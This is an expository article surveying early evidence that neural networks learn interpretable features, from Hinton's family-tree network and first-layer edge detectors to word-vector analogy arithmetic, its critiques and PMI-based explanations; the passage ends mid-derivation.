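# Early evidence that neural networks learn interpretable features, from word vectors to curve circuits

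## What a learned feature is and what would show that one exists

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of the steps, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in them, example by example, until the outputs are close to the correct ones. The trained network may work very well, but its millions of numbers come with no explanation, and interpretability research tries to find out what they do.

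Experiments between 2013 and 2021 suggested that some of these internal quantities have meanings people can put into words. In language models, the difference between the numbers for "man" and "woman" seemed to represent gender. In image classifiers, single units responded to curves at a particular angle. Most arguments over these findings are about which kinds of tests support which kinds of claims.

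### Units, weights and layers

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron, which takes a single number as its value for a given input. That number is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layers below. A unit j multiplies every incoming activation y_i by a weight w_ji, which is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and adds up the results:

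x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i

Unit i excites unit j if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An adjustable constant, the bias, shifts the total up or down. The unit then passes the total through a non-linear function. Without this function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Networks of the 1980s used an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Image networks since 2012 have mostly used the rectifier, or ReLU, which is max(0, x), so a negative total becomes zero and a positive total passes through unchanged. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) found that networks with rectifiers trained several times faster.

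Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the training procedure that is still the basis of the field. It measures the error as half the sum of squared differences between the actual and desired outputs, works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The task specifies desired values only for the output units, so the procedure has to determine when the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, should be active. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

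An edge in the corner of a photograph looks much like an edge in the middle, so a convolutional layer in an image network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position. The first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network has 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Each kernel produces a map of responses across the image, called a channel. By convention, a whole channel counts as one unit because all its responses come from the same detector.

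Much of the early work on visual features concerns one such network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that paid workers had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. The contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. InceptionV1 has 22 layers of weights, with rectifiers throughout. An ensemble of seven versions won in 2014, with the correct label missing from its top five guesses for 6.67% of the images. A single version given one crop of each image had an error rate of 10.07% on the same measure.

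### A layer as a space

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 channels on a 28 by 28 grid of positions, so the layer's state at any one position is a list of 480 numbers. That list can be treated as a point in a 480-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. Points near each other in such a space can correspond to images with similar content. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the last hidden layer of their network, which has 4,096 units, and found the training photographs closest to a given test photograph in that layer's space. The photographs closest to one of an elephant showed elephants in various poses, although the pictures had little in common pixel by pixel.

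A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the units in the layer. Given activations a_i and chosen coefficients v_i, the activation along the direction is Σ_i v_i · a_i. A single unit is the simplest case, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Other combinations are also worth considering because each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of this kind, so it can use a quantity spread over twenty units as easily as one held in a single unit.

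### What counts as a feature

A feature is a unit or direction whose activation tracks a property of the input that a person can state, though usage varies. In *Zoom In*, an essay that set out a programme for studying networks unit by unit, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use "feature" for any number computed from the input, and call it a "meaningful feature" when someone can articulate the property it tracks.

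In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) avoided the question of whether a network really understands a property. Instead of saying that activity in a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom the unit is active. The unit then divides the inputs into two groups, with borderline cases where its activity is intermediate. On this view, the name "old" is a hypothesis about where the dividing line is, and further inputs can prove it wrong.

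Three different claims tend to travel under the word "feature", and it helps to keep them apart:

- Information about the property is present in the layer, so that some method can read it out.
- One unit or one direction carries that information.
- The network uses the unit or direction in producing its output.

The claim that a network contains the information that a photograph shows a dog is weak, because the raw pixels already contain it and a powerful enough program can extract it. The claim that a single direction carries "dog" is stronger, because it means the earlier layers have extracted that information. Even this does not show that the later layers use it. A unit might track dogs closely while its outgoing weights are near zero, or it might respond to fur, so that the later layers receive a signal that only correlates with dogs in most photographs.

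### Kinds of evidence

Suppose someone suspects that a unit detects dogs. The easiest check is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. If they all show dogs, the unit may detect dogs, but it may instead detect fur, and the top few pictures don't show what produces moderate activations. Sampling the whole range of activations is better, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, where middling activations went with imperfect or slightly rotated curves.

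In feature visualisation, a program synthesises an input by adjusting the pixels of an image to raise the unit's activation. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the resulting image is there to make the unit fire. However, the image may resemble nothing in the real world, and it shows only one way of exciting the unit when there may be several.

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation as one property of the input varies, such as the angle of a line. It shows where the response falls off as well as where it peaks. But the experimenter has to pick the property, and the unit may be sensitive to something nobody thought to vary. Comparing a unit's activity with human labels tests many properties at once. People mark where each concept appears in a large set of images, and a score measures how well the unit's activity matches the marks, counting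 misses and false alarms. Researchers can use this score to compare hundreds of units. However, matches with concepts missing from the list don't count towards it, and a unit that responds to something closely correlated with a concept can also score well.

These tests examine what activates a unit, but they don't show whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers ablate the unit by setting its activation to zero or another constant, then measure what the network gets wrong. If a specific ability gets worse, that is evidence that the network relies on the unit. A result with no loss is harder to interpret, since other units may carry the same information.

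Reading a unit's weights can show the most. The incoming weights show how the unit computes its response, which lets researchers predict how it will respond to untested inputs, and the outgoing weights show which later units use it. Olah and colleagues propose testing one's understanding of the mechanism by setting the weights by hand and checking whether the artificial unit behaves like the original. But a weight connects two units, so interpreting it requires already knowing what the other unit does. There are also usually many small weights whose role remains unclear, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge for the curve detectors.

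Several of these methods come from the study of animal vision. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from individual brain cells in anaesthetised cats while they shone small shapes of light on the retina. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit. They effectively ran a tuning test by rotating the slit, which weakened the response, and a horizontal slit had no effect. In a larger series, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, found that for many cells a turn of 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly reduced or abolished the response.

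The discovery was partly accidental. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded in 1958 did not respond to spots of light, until one fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a new stimulus into the instrument. Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that when small spots could not predict a cell's behaviour, they had to search for the best stimulus by trial and error and could over- or underestimate its complexity. Researchers run the same risk when they name a unit after the images that activate it most strongly.

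### Hinton's family trees

Hinton's 1986 experiment is an early case where nearly everything about a set of learned features can be inspected. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 facts about these people, each of the form "person 1, relationship, person 2". The network received person 1 and the relationship and had to produce person 2. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it had to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

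Each of the 24 people had one input unit, so the input made any two people equally similar. Hinton chose this scheme to remove every cue that might have suggested useful features. The 24 person units fed a group of only six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another group of six. Both groups fed a middle layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times, and by the end it answered all 100 correctly.

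To see what the six hidden units for people had learned to represent, Hinton looked at their incoming weights. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so apart from the constant bias, a hidden unit's total input is the weight from that person. Its 24 incoming weights therefore determine its response to every possible input person, which makes this an unusually complete test.

Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation and was moderately active for the middle one, while unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. The inputs and outputs did not explicitly contain these categories. Most of the other units did not distinguish nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place on the other tree produced very similar patterns of activity, and what the network learned about one family could apply to the other.

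None of the six units encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He explained that the relationship terms make it redundant. "Aunt" already requires the answer to be a woman, whoever the question is about, and one of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of person 2. If the list had included a neutral word like "spouse", the sex of person 1 would have mattered. The example shows that a network may not represent what seems most salient to people.

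Of the three claims, presence is trivial here, because a person's identity determines their generation and nationality. The claim that single units carried these properties is about as secure as such a finding can be, because the weights cover every case. The evidence for use is more indirect. Hinton held back four facts and trained the network twice from different random starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple correlations between inputs and outputs could not have produced those answers, because in training the people in question had never appeared with the correct answer and had appeared with others. So the network must have used the structure of the trees, and information about person 1 could reach the output only through the person units. However, four test facts and two runs are a small basis for this claim.

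Two further details limit how far this case generalises. Only three of the six person units were named. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. The result is tidy partly because of that choice and partly because the small world the network learned was built from a few clean distinctions.

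### Edges, and the question beyond them

Researchers accepted one kind of feature in image networks early. When Krizhevsky and colleagues displayed the 96 first-layer kernels of their network as small pictures, many were striped patches, each selective for a certain orientation and fineness of detail, and others were blobs of colour. The striped kind are called Gabor filters, after a mathematical function that describes stripes that fade with distance from the centre. They respond to edges and bars at a particular angle, much as many cells in the cat's visual cortex do. First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so they can be viewed as pictures without first interpreting another layer.

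These filters also appear very regularly. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers who find anything else in the first layer suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. The same patterns appear with different sets of natural images and different training objectives, including some that involve no labels. To measure how general each layer was, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, froze its lower layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. Freezing the first one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Freezing the first four or more reduced it further, partly because the frozen units had adapted during training to neighbouring units that were then replaced. Such transfer shows that a layer computes something useful for more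 than one task, but not that anyone can say what it computes.

Researchers disagreed about the layers beyond the first. According to Olah and colleagues, some took meaningful units almost for granted, while others thought that networks relied mainly on texture, local structure or patterns imperceptible to people, and that the supposed examples of meaningful units were misreadings. The sceptics had reason for doubt, because the error that training reduces is calculated from the outputs alone. Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same error, even if one has a unit for generation and the other spreads the same information over all its units in a form that no one could describe.

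Hinton argued that good features make the regularities of a domain easy to express, and that a network that captures those regularities can handle new cases. But he acknowledged that he knew of no general theory of how one should generalise from a set of examples, and could only show that the procedure gave sensible results in particular domains. His domain was based on a family tree, whereas photographs and ordinary text come with no such diagram. Training on them still rewards only correct outputs, so it isn't clear why anything inside the network should be nameable.

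## Word-vector arithmetic with king, man, woman and queen

A neural network that learns only to predict the next word may still learn relations between words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman". The result was very close to the vector for "queen". The difference between two word vectors, called a vector offset, seemed to represent the relation between the words, such as gender for "woman" minus "man" and the plural for "apples" minus "apple".

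The geometry dates to 1973, when the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space and that people solve an analogy by completing a parallelogram. According to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), the idea worked well for a small set of animal words, but little progress followed. The 2013 word vectors were new because the points were learned from text, by training that did not aim to produce parallelograms.

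### The vectors and the offset method

The network was a recurrent one, which reads a text word by word and carries its hidden layer over from each word to the next. At step t it computes

s(t) = f(U·w(t) + W·s(t−1))

p(t) = g(V·s(t))

Here w(t) is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current word's place and 0 everywhere else. The hidden layer is s(t), f is the S-shaped function, and g turns the totals into a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights in U, V and W to make the actual next words more probable. Since w(t) contains a single 1, multiplying U by w(t) selects one column of U, which is the word's vector. Hinton had interpreted his family-tree network by examining the same kind of weights, for people instead of words. He looked at one hidden unit at a time, whereas an offset is a direction across all of them.

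Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used networks trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. The word vectors had 80, 320 or 640 dimensions, and vectors from a composite of several networks had 1,600.

To answer a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled every vector to length 1 and computed

y = b − a + c

No word is likely to sit exactly at y, so the answer is the word x with the highest cosine similarity to it:

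cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", a, b and c are the vectors for "man", "woman" and "king", and adding the offset b − a to c should give a vector close to the one for "queen".

The researchers tested the vectors on 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", rather than on analogies like the king and queen one. They built the questions from frequent adjectives, nouns and verbs in newspaper text. With 1,600-number vectors, 39.6% of the answers were correct, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy was much higher for verbs (62.2%) than for nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%). The best version of latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses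 a table of word counts into short vectors, scored 16.5% when trained on the same text.

A second test, from the 2012 research competition SemEval, covered meaning. People had supplied word pairs for 79 relations, and others had picked the best and worst examples of each. The task is to rank the pairs in the same order as people did, for instance by judging how well dish:bowl matches clothing:shirt. Over 69 relations, the vectors' ranking had an average correlation of 0.275 with the human one. That is weak, but higher than the best earlier system's 0.230, and the network had not been trained for the task.

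### word2vec and the Google questions

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) greatly reduced the computation needed to produce word vectors. They removed the non-linear hidden layer, which took most of the computing time, and kept only the word vectors and a simple classifier. One version of the model predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors for the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts the words around it. The resulting software was word2vec, and its vectors became standard in later studies.

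The team also wrote a larger test of 19,544 questions, usually called the Google set, with 8,869 about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Its 14 categories include capitals, currencies, family words, plurals and past tenses. Only exact matches counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. With the same training data and 640 numbers per word, accuracy was 55% on meaning and 59% on grammar for skip-gram, compared with 9% and 36% for the recurrent network's vectors. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and 6 billion words of news as training data, reached 65.6% overall.

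Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using a single pair's offset, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. One would expect this if each pair's offset is a shared direction plus a lot of noise.

Two details affect the work's value as evidence. The Google researchers designed the new models to maximise accuracy at this arithmetic, so word2vec's high scores are less surprising than those of the recurrent network, which learned the regularity as a by-product. The researchers also note in brackets that they excluded the question's own words when searching for the nearest word, so a question about "man", "woman" and "king" could not have any of those three as its answer.

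### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic has a plainer description. Write out the cosine between a candidate x and the target, with every word vector at length 1:

cos(x, b − a + c) = (x·b − x·a + x·c) / ‖b − a + c‖

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change which one wins. For vectors of length 1 the product x·b is simply cos(x, b). The winner is therefore the word that maximises

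cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

"Queen" scores highest because it is similar to "woman" and to "king" and less similar to "man". A word can score high on this sum even if no two offsets are parallel.

Levy and Goldberg also tested a rule that matches the direction of the offsets, choosing the x that maximises cos(x − c, b − a). With word2vec vectors, accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% when adding and subtracting the vectors to 14.5% with this rule. They explained that direction alone finds feminine words, but not necessarily royal ones. On the SemEval task, where the candidate pairs are already closely related, the direction rule did better (44.8% against 38.5%). Through their own trials and by writing to the researchers, they established that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used the direction rule for their SemEval result.

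A sum of similarities can go wrong when one term is much larger than the rest. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?". The answer should resemble England, because both are countries, and Baghdad, because of geography and culture, but not London. With vectors that they made directly from word counts, the two leading candidates scored

Iraq (the right answer): 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217

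Mosul (a city in Iraq): 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244

The wrong answer wins. Iraq is more like England than Mosul is, but both of those similarities are tiny, and closeness to Baghdad decides the matter. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing instead, with a small constant to avoid division by zero:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

With multiplication, a 50% increase in a small similarity affects the score as much as a 50% increase in a large one. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236. Addition led to the same mistake with the word2vec vectors, and multiplication corrected it.

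### Counts without a network

The count vectors in this example involve no neural network. Levy and Goldberg went through 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and recorded, for each of 189,533 words, which words appeared one or two places before or after it. Every combination of neighbour and position is one number in the vector, which makes roughly 750,000 numbers per word, nearly all of them zero. The number for a word w and a context k is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

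PMI(w, k) = log [ P(w, k) / (P(w) · P(k)) ]

Levy and Goldberg set negative values to zero.

With the multiplication rule, these count-based vectors answered 68.2% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for word2vec vectors trained on the same text. On the 8,000 grammatical questions, the count-based vectors scored 56.8% and word2vec scored 59.1%. The count-based vectors did better on capitals, while word2vec did better on family words and most verb forms.

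A person can also read the count vectors, because each number belongs to a known context. When Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for "woman" and "queen" number by number to find what they share, the highest values belonged mostly to the names of historical queens and other women, such as Adeliza and Nzinga. Common words like "she" and "her" also appeared, with lower values.

Levy and Goldberg concluded that training preserves patterns already present in the counts of which words occur near each other, rather than discovering new ones. On this account, the regularity comes from the text, not the network, and later researchers have tried to explain why such counts would produce straight-line structure. The learned vectors are still not trivial, because word2vec preserves the pattern using 600 numbers per word instead of 750,000.

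The tie between word2vec and the counts also depends on multiplying the similarities. With addition, word2vec scored 62.7% on the Google set and the counts scored 45.1%. On the grammatical set, the scores were 54.0% and 29.0%. Multiplying similarities is not the same as adding an offset. So although the counts contain about as much information about these relations as word2vec's vectors do, there is less evidence that they encode it as constant offsets.

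### Allowing the question words as answers

The method depends heavily on discarding the question words, as described in the bracketed remark. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran it on the Google set without that step. The word nearest to b − a + c was c, the starting word (king in king − man + woman), in 93% of cases, and b (woman) in another 5%.

Linzen then tested how much of the success remains without adding the offset. One of his baselines ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. If "bananas" is the closest word to "banana", this baseline gets the plural right without any information about plurals. It scored 0.70 on the plural questions. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it scored 0.45.

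Plurals were the extreme case. Over all 14 categories, for vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, the full method scored 0.60. Leaving out *a* reduced the score to about 0.31, and leaving out both *a* and *b* reduced it to about 0.24. The offset method beat the baselines in every category, so the offset does contribute, but raw accuracy also reflects the tendency of related words to be neighbours. Linzen also found that vectors trained with a two-word window had the lowest overall accuracy but gained the most over the baselines, and so gave the best evidence of consistent offsets.

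He also reversed the questions. If a fixed offset leads from cities to states, its negative should lead back equally well. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17 on US cities and from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals. It fell for cities because many cities share a state, so no single offset can lead back to all of them. Capitals and countries pair one to one, so this doesn't explain the drop for capitals.

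Linzen granted that any sensible person would also rule out the question words, but argued that a rule built into the solver may improve its answers without being evidence of how the space is organised. Rogers, Drozd and Li reached a similar conclusion in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, and argued that the method depends on how close together the words already are. The practice has continued despite both criticisms. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven models on analogy questions and still removed the three question words from the possible answers.

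### Stereotypes found by analogy

The exclusion rule mattered outside the technical literature because analogies became a popular way of showing that word vectors absorb prejudice. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy produced by word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The paper also reports the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

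Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the software could not have given the unbiased answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" That answer is "computer programmer", but the code excluded any term already in the question. When they removed this restriction, the software returned "computer programmer". For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

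This does not show that the vectors are unbiased. Allowing question words as answers also cut accuracy on the Google set from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the method then returned one of those words, including "king" for the royal question. Since the method returns its starting word almost regardless of the question, the answer "doctor" is not evidence of fairness. The homemaker example is weak evidence for or against bias.

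Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a second procedure that leaves less room for choosing a suggestive question. It searches for pairs of words x and y that are at most a distance of 1 apart and whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he". Of the 150 pairs it produced, at least five out of ten crowd workers rated 72 as appropriate to gender and 29 as stereotyped. Nissim and colleagues found that this procedure is sensitive to its settings. With "doctor" as the first word and man and woman as the gender pair, they got "nurse" when the possible answers were the 25,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. This procedure can't return "doctor" for both sexes either, because a pair of identical words scores zero.

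Other results in the 2016 paper do not rely on analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed where 327 occupation words fall along the direction from "he" to "she". These positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are, and 0.81 with the positions in a different set of vectors, made from web pages by another method (GloVe). The researchers then took the offsets between the words in ten gendered pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, and looked for the directions along which these offsets vary most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, while ten random vectors show no such dominant direction.

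This is better evidence than the king and queen example that gender is a direction among word vectors, because it pools ten pairs and doesn't depend on excluding any answers. It also shows that the direction is only approximate. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that the ten offsets "are not parallel in practice" and gave several reasons, including that words have other senses ("to grandfather" a regulation has no female counterpart) and that counts from any finite text are noisy.

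Bolukbasi and colleagues then removed the gender direction from words that ought to be neutral, which amounts to an ablation. Crowd workers found fewer stereotypes in the resulting analogies, and the vectors did about as well on standard tests as before. But in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg argued that such procedures hide the gender associations without removing them. If they are right, that one direction holds much of the information about gender but not all of it.

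### Measuring the offsets themselves

The critics had shown that the analogy test is a poor measure, but not whether the offsets are consistent. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) set out to measure that consistency directly in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

They first explained why the starting word keeps winning. Call the correct answer d, the offset in the question o = b − a, and the offset it ought to match o′ = d − c. For vectors of length 1, the correct answer scores higher than the starting word only if

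o·o′ > 1 − cos(c, d)

The left side measures how well the offsets agree, and the right side measures how far apart c and d are. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition reduces to an angle of less than 60 degrees between them, or a cosine above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found much lower values when they tested the word2vec vectors on BATS, a set of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. For inflections such as plurals and verb endings, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.295. Pairs of random words average 0.000, so 0.295 is far from chance but too low for the literal arithmetic to work.

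A positive average cosine can arise even when the space doesn't encode which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Some sets of deliberately mismatched pairs did have higher average cosines than the true pairs.

Fournier and colleagues compared the true pairs of each relation with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen offsets from true pairs are more parallel than two from shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the offsets from true pairs are always more parallel. The table gives their results for word2vec.

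| Type of relation | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb endings) | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (prefixes and suffixes that form new words) | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| Facts (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.539 |

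Accuracy on factual relations does not fall when words from the question are allowed as answers, probably because one of those words can be the correct answer in some relations, such as country and language.

The original claim holds up well for grammar. A score of 0.851 means that the offset from one singular noun to its plural resembles the offset for other nouns more than two clusters of words could explain. GloVe vectors scored about the same, and vectors that draw on a hand-built knowledge base reached 0.924. The claim is much weaker for facts. In the group that includes the relation between countries and capitals, which helped make word vectors famous, a true pair of offsets is more parallel than a shuffled pair only about 56% of the time. Much of the success with capitals must come from their being close to their own countries and from countries and capitals occupying separate regions.

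The solid part of this evidence is grammatical. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call such analogies trivially easy, since anyone can get from "zoop" to "zooping" without knowing what the word means. That is true for a reader who sees the letters, but the networks of 2013 received each word as a position in a list, with no spelling. At the input, "walk" and "walking" had no more in common than "walk" and "banana", so any regularity in their vectors must come from the words that appear around them in text.

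Some relations cannot be represented by a fixed offset, however the model is trained. If the same offset led from "possible" to "impossible" and back again, it would have to equal its own negative, which only zero does. A fixed offset therefore cannot represent opposites, and synonyms fail for the same reason. Human judgements of relations also differ from the geometry. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but when Chen and colleagues asked people how similar the relations in two word pairs were, the ratings sometimes depended on which pair came first. Angry:smile followed by exhausted:run scored 4.76 out of 7, while the reverse order scored only 2.36.

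Within those limits, more recent work has tended to support the parallelogram model. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had 390 people rate about 4,000 analogies completed by humans and by language models. Completions that fitted the parallelogram more closely got better ratings, even though the parallelogram poorly predicts the completions people produce themselves. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested how well a linear formula captures each BATS relation in GloVe and in two newer language models. The fit was nearly perfect for inflection and derivation and clearly worse for facts and word meaning. It was generally better in the newer models than in GloVe.

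## Why word vectors carry linear structure

In word2vec, the offset from a singular noun to its plural is roughly the same for many nouns, so two such pairs form an approximate parallelogram, although nothing in the training rewards this. A full explanation requires knowing what numbers the training produces from a given text and why those numbers would place words in parallelograms. Researchers largely answered the first question in 2014. The second is still in dispute, though work since 2025 has come much closer to an answer.

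### word2vec as a compressed table of PMI

The standard version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour. Training uses real pairs of words that occurred near each other in the text. For each real pair, it adds k fake pairs by keeping the focus word and drawing the neighbour at random. The model takes the dot product of the focus word's vector w and the neighbour's vector c, and a sigmoid function turns w·c into a probability that the pair is real.

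The best value of w·c follows from a short calculation, as Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Suppose a given pair turns up n times as a real pair and m times as a fake one. The best estimate of the probability that it is real is n/(n + m), and the S-shaped function returns that value when w·c = log(n/m). Here n is proportional to P(w, c), the rate at which the two words really occur together, and m is proportional to k · P(w) · P(c), which is k times the rate expected by chance. So

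w·c = log [ P(w, c) / (k · P(w) · P(c)) ] = PMI(w, c) − log k

This is the same PMI that Levy and Goldberg used in their count vectors. With natural logarithms, a pair of words that occurs together three times as often as chance would predict has a PMI of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The PMI is 0 if the pair occurs together exactly as often as chance would predict, and negative if it does so less often.

Training therefore approximates a huge table, with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and PMI − log k in each cell, by multiplying two much smaller tables. This is called matrix factorisation. With Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, the table has about 36 billion cells. The formula holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell. Vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short, so they can only approximate the table, and word2vec's training penalises errors on frequent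 pairs more than errors on rare ones.

The compromise matters for analogies. Levy and Goldberg tested the table itself, with negative values set to zero, and it came within 0.0001% of the best possible training score. Word2vec vectors of 1,000 numbers missed that score by about 7%. But word2vec answered 62.7% of the grammatical analogies correctly at its best setting, while the table answered only 46.6%. A standard least-squares compression of the table answered 44.8%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that the extra weight on frequent pairs helps, because grammatical analogies depend on common words like "the" and "many", but they left the question open.

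The formula does make the second part of the problem precise. If the vectors could hold the whole table, king − man + woman would equal queen only if, for every neighbour c,

PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = PMI(queen, c) − PMI(woman, c)

A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. So for "king" minus "man" to equal "queen" minus "woman", if "crown" is 20 times as likely to appear near "king" as near "man", it must also be 20 times as likely near "queen" as near "woman". The same must hold for thousands of other neighbours. A theory of word analogies has to explain why ordinary text would come close to matching these ratios.

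### Earlier theories and their assumptions

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modeled text as generated by a slow random walk. A "discourse vector" represents the current topic and changes slightly at each step, and words whose vectors align more closely with it are more likely to appear. They also assumed that word vectors are scattered evenly in all directions. From this they derived that the dot product of two word vectors approximates the words' PMI even when the vectors have few dimensions, a case that Levy and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. They noted that the errors in this approximation seem to be larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so they could make the vector arithmetic fail. They argued that the even scatter in relatively few dimensions reduces these errors.

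Later researchers questioned the assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Any symmetric table can be broken down into independent patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a strength, called its eigenvalue. If word vectors were spread evenly, the main patterns in the PMI table would all be equally strong. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that in real text their strengths vary widely. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, notes that the random-walk model ties the length of a word's vector to the word's frequency in a way that word2vec and GloVe vectors do not follow.

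A different approach, by Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, starts from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found around "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" appear together. They proved that

PMI row of king = PMI row of man + PMI row of royal + error terms

One error term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other statistically. Adding "royal" also leads from "woman" to "queen", so the two offsets are equal apart from the errors. This argument needs no assumption about how vectors are scattered. But the equation holds for any words, even unrelated ones, so it explains the analogy only if the errors are small or cancel. Allen and Hospedales also had to assume that word2vec's compression preserves sums in the full table. *Paraphrases do not explain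 word analogies* (2021) rejects the account outright.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues begin with the words' meanings instead of the geometry. In their model a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, noun or adjective, each written as +1 or −1. Their central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. The rate at which two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute:

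P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) = F₁ · F₂ · … · F_d

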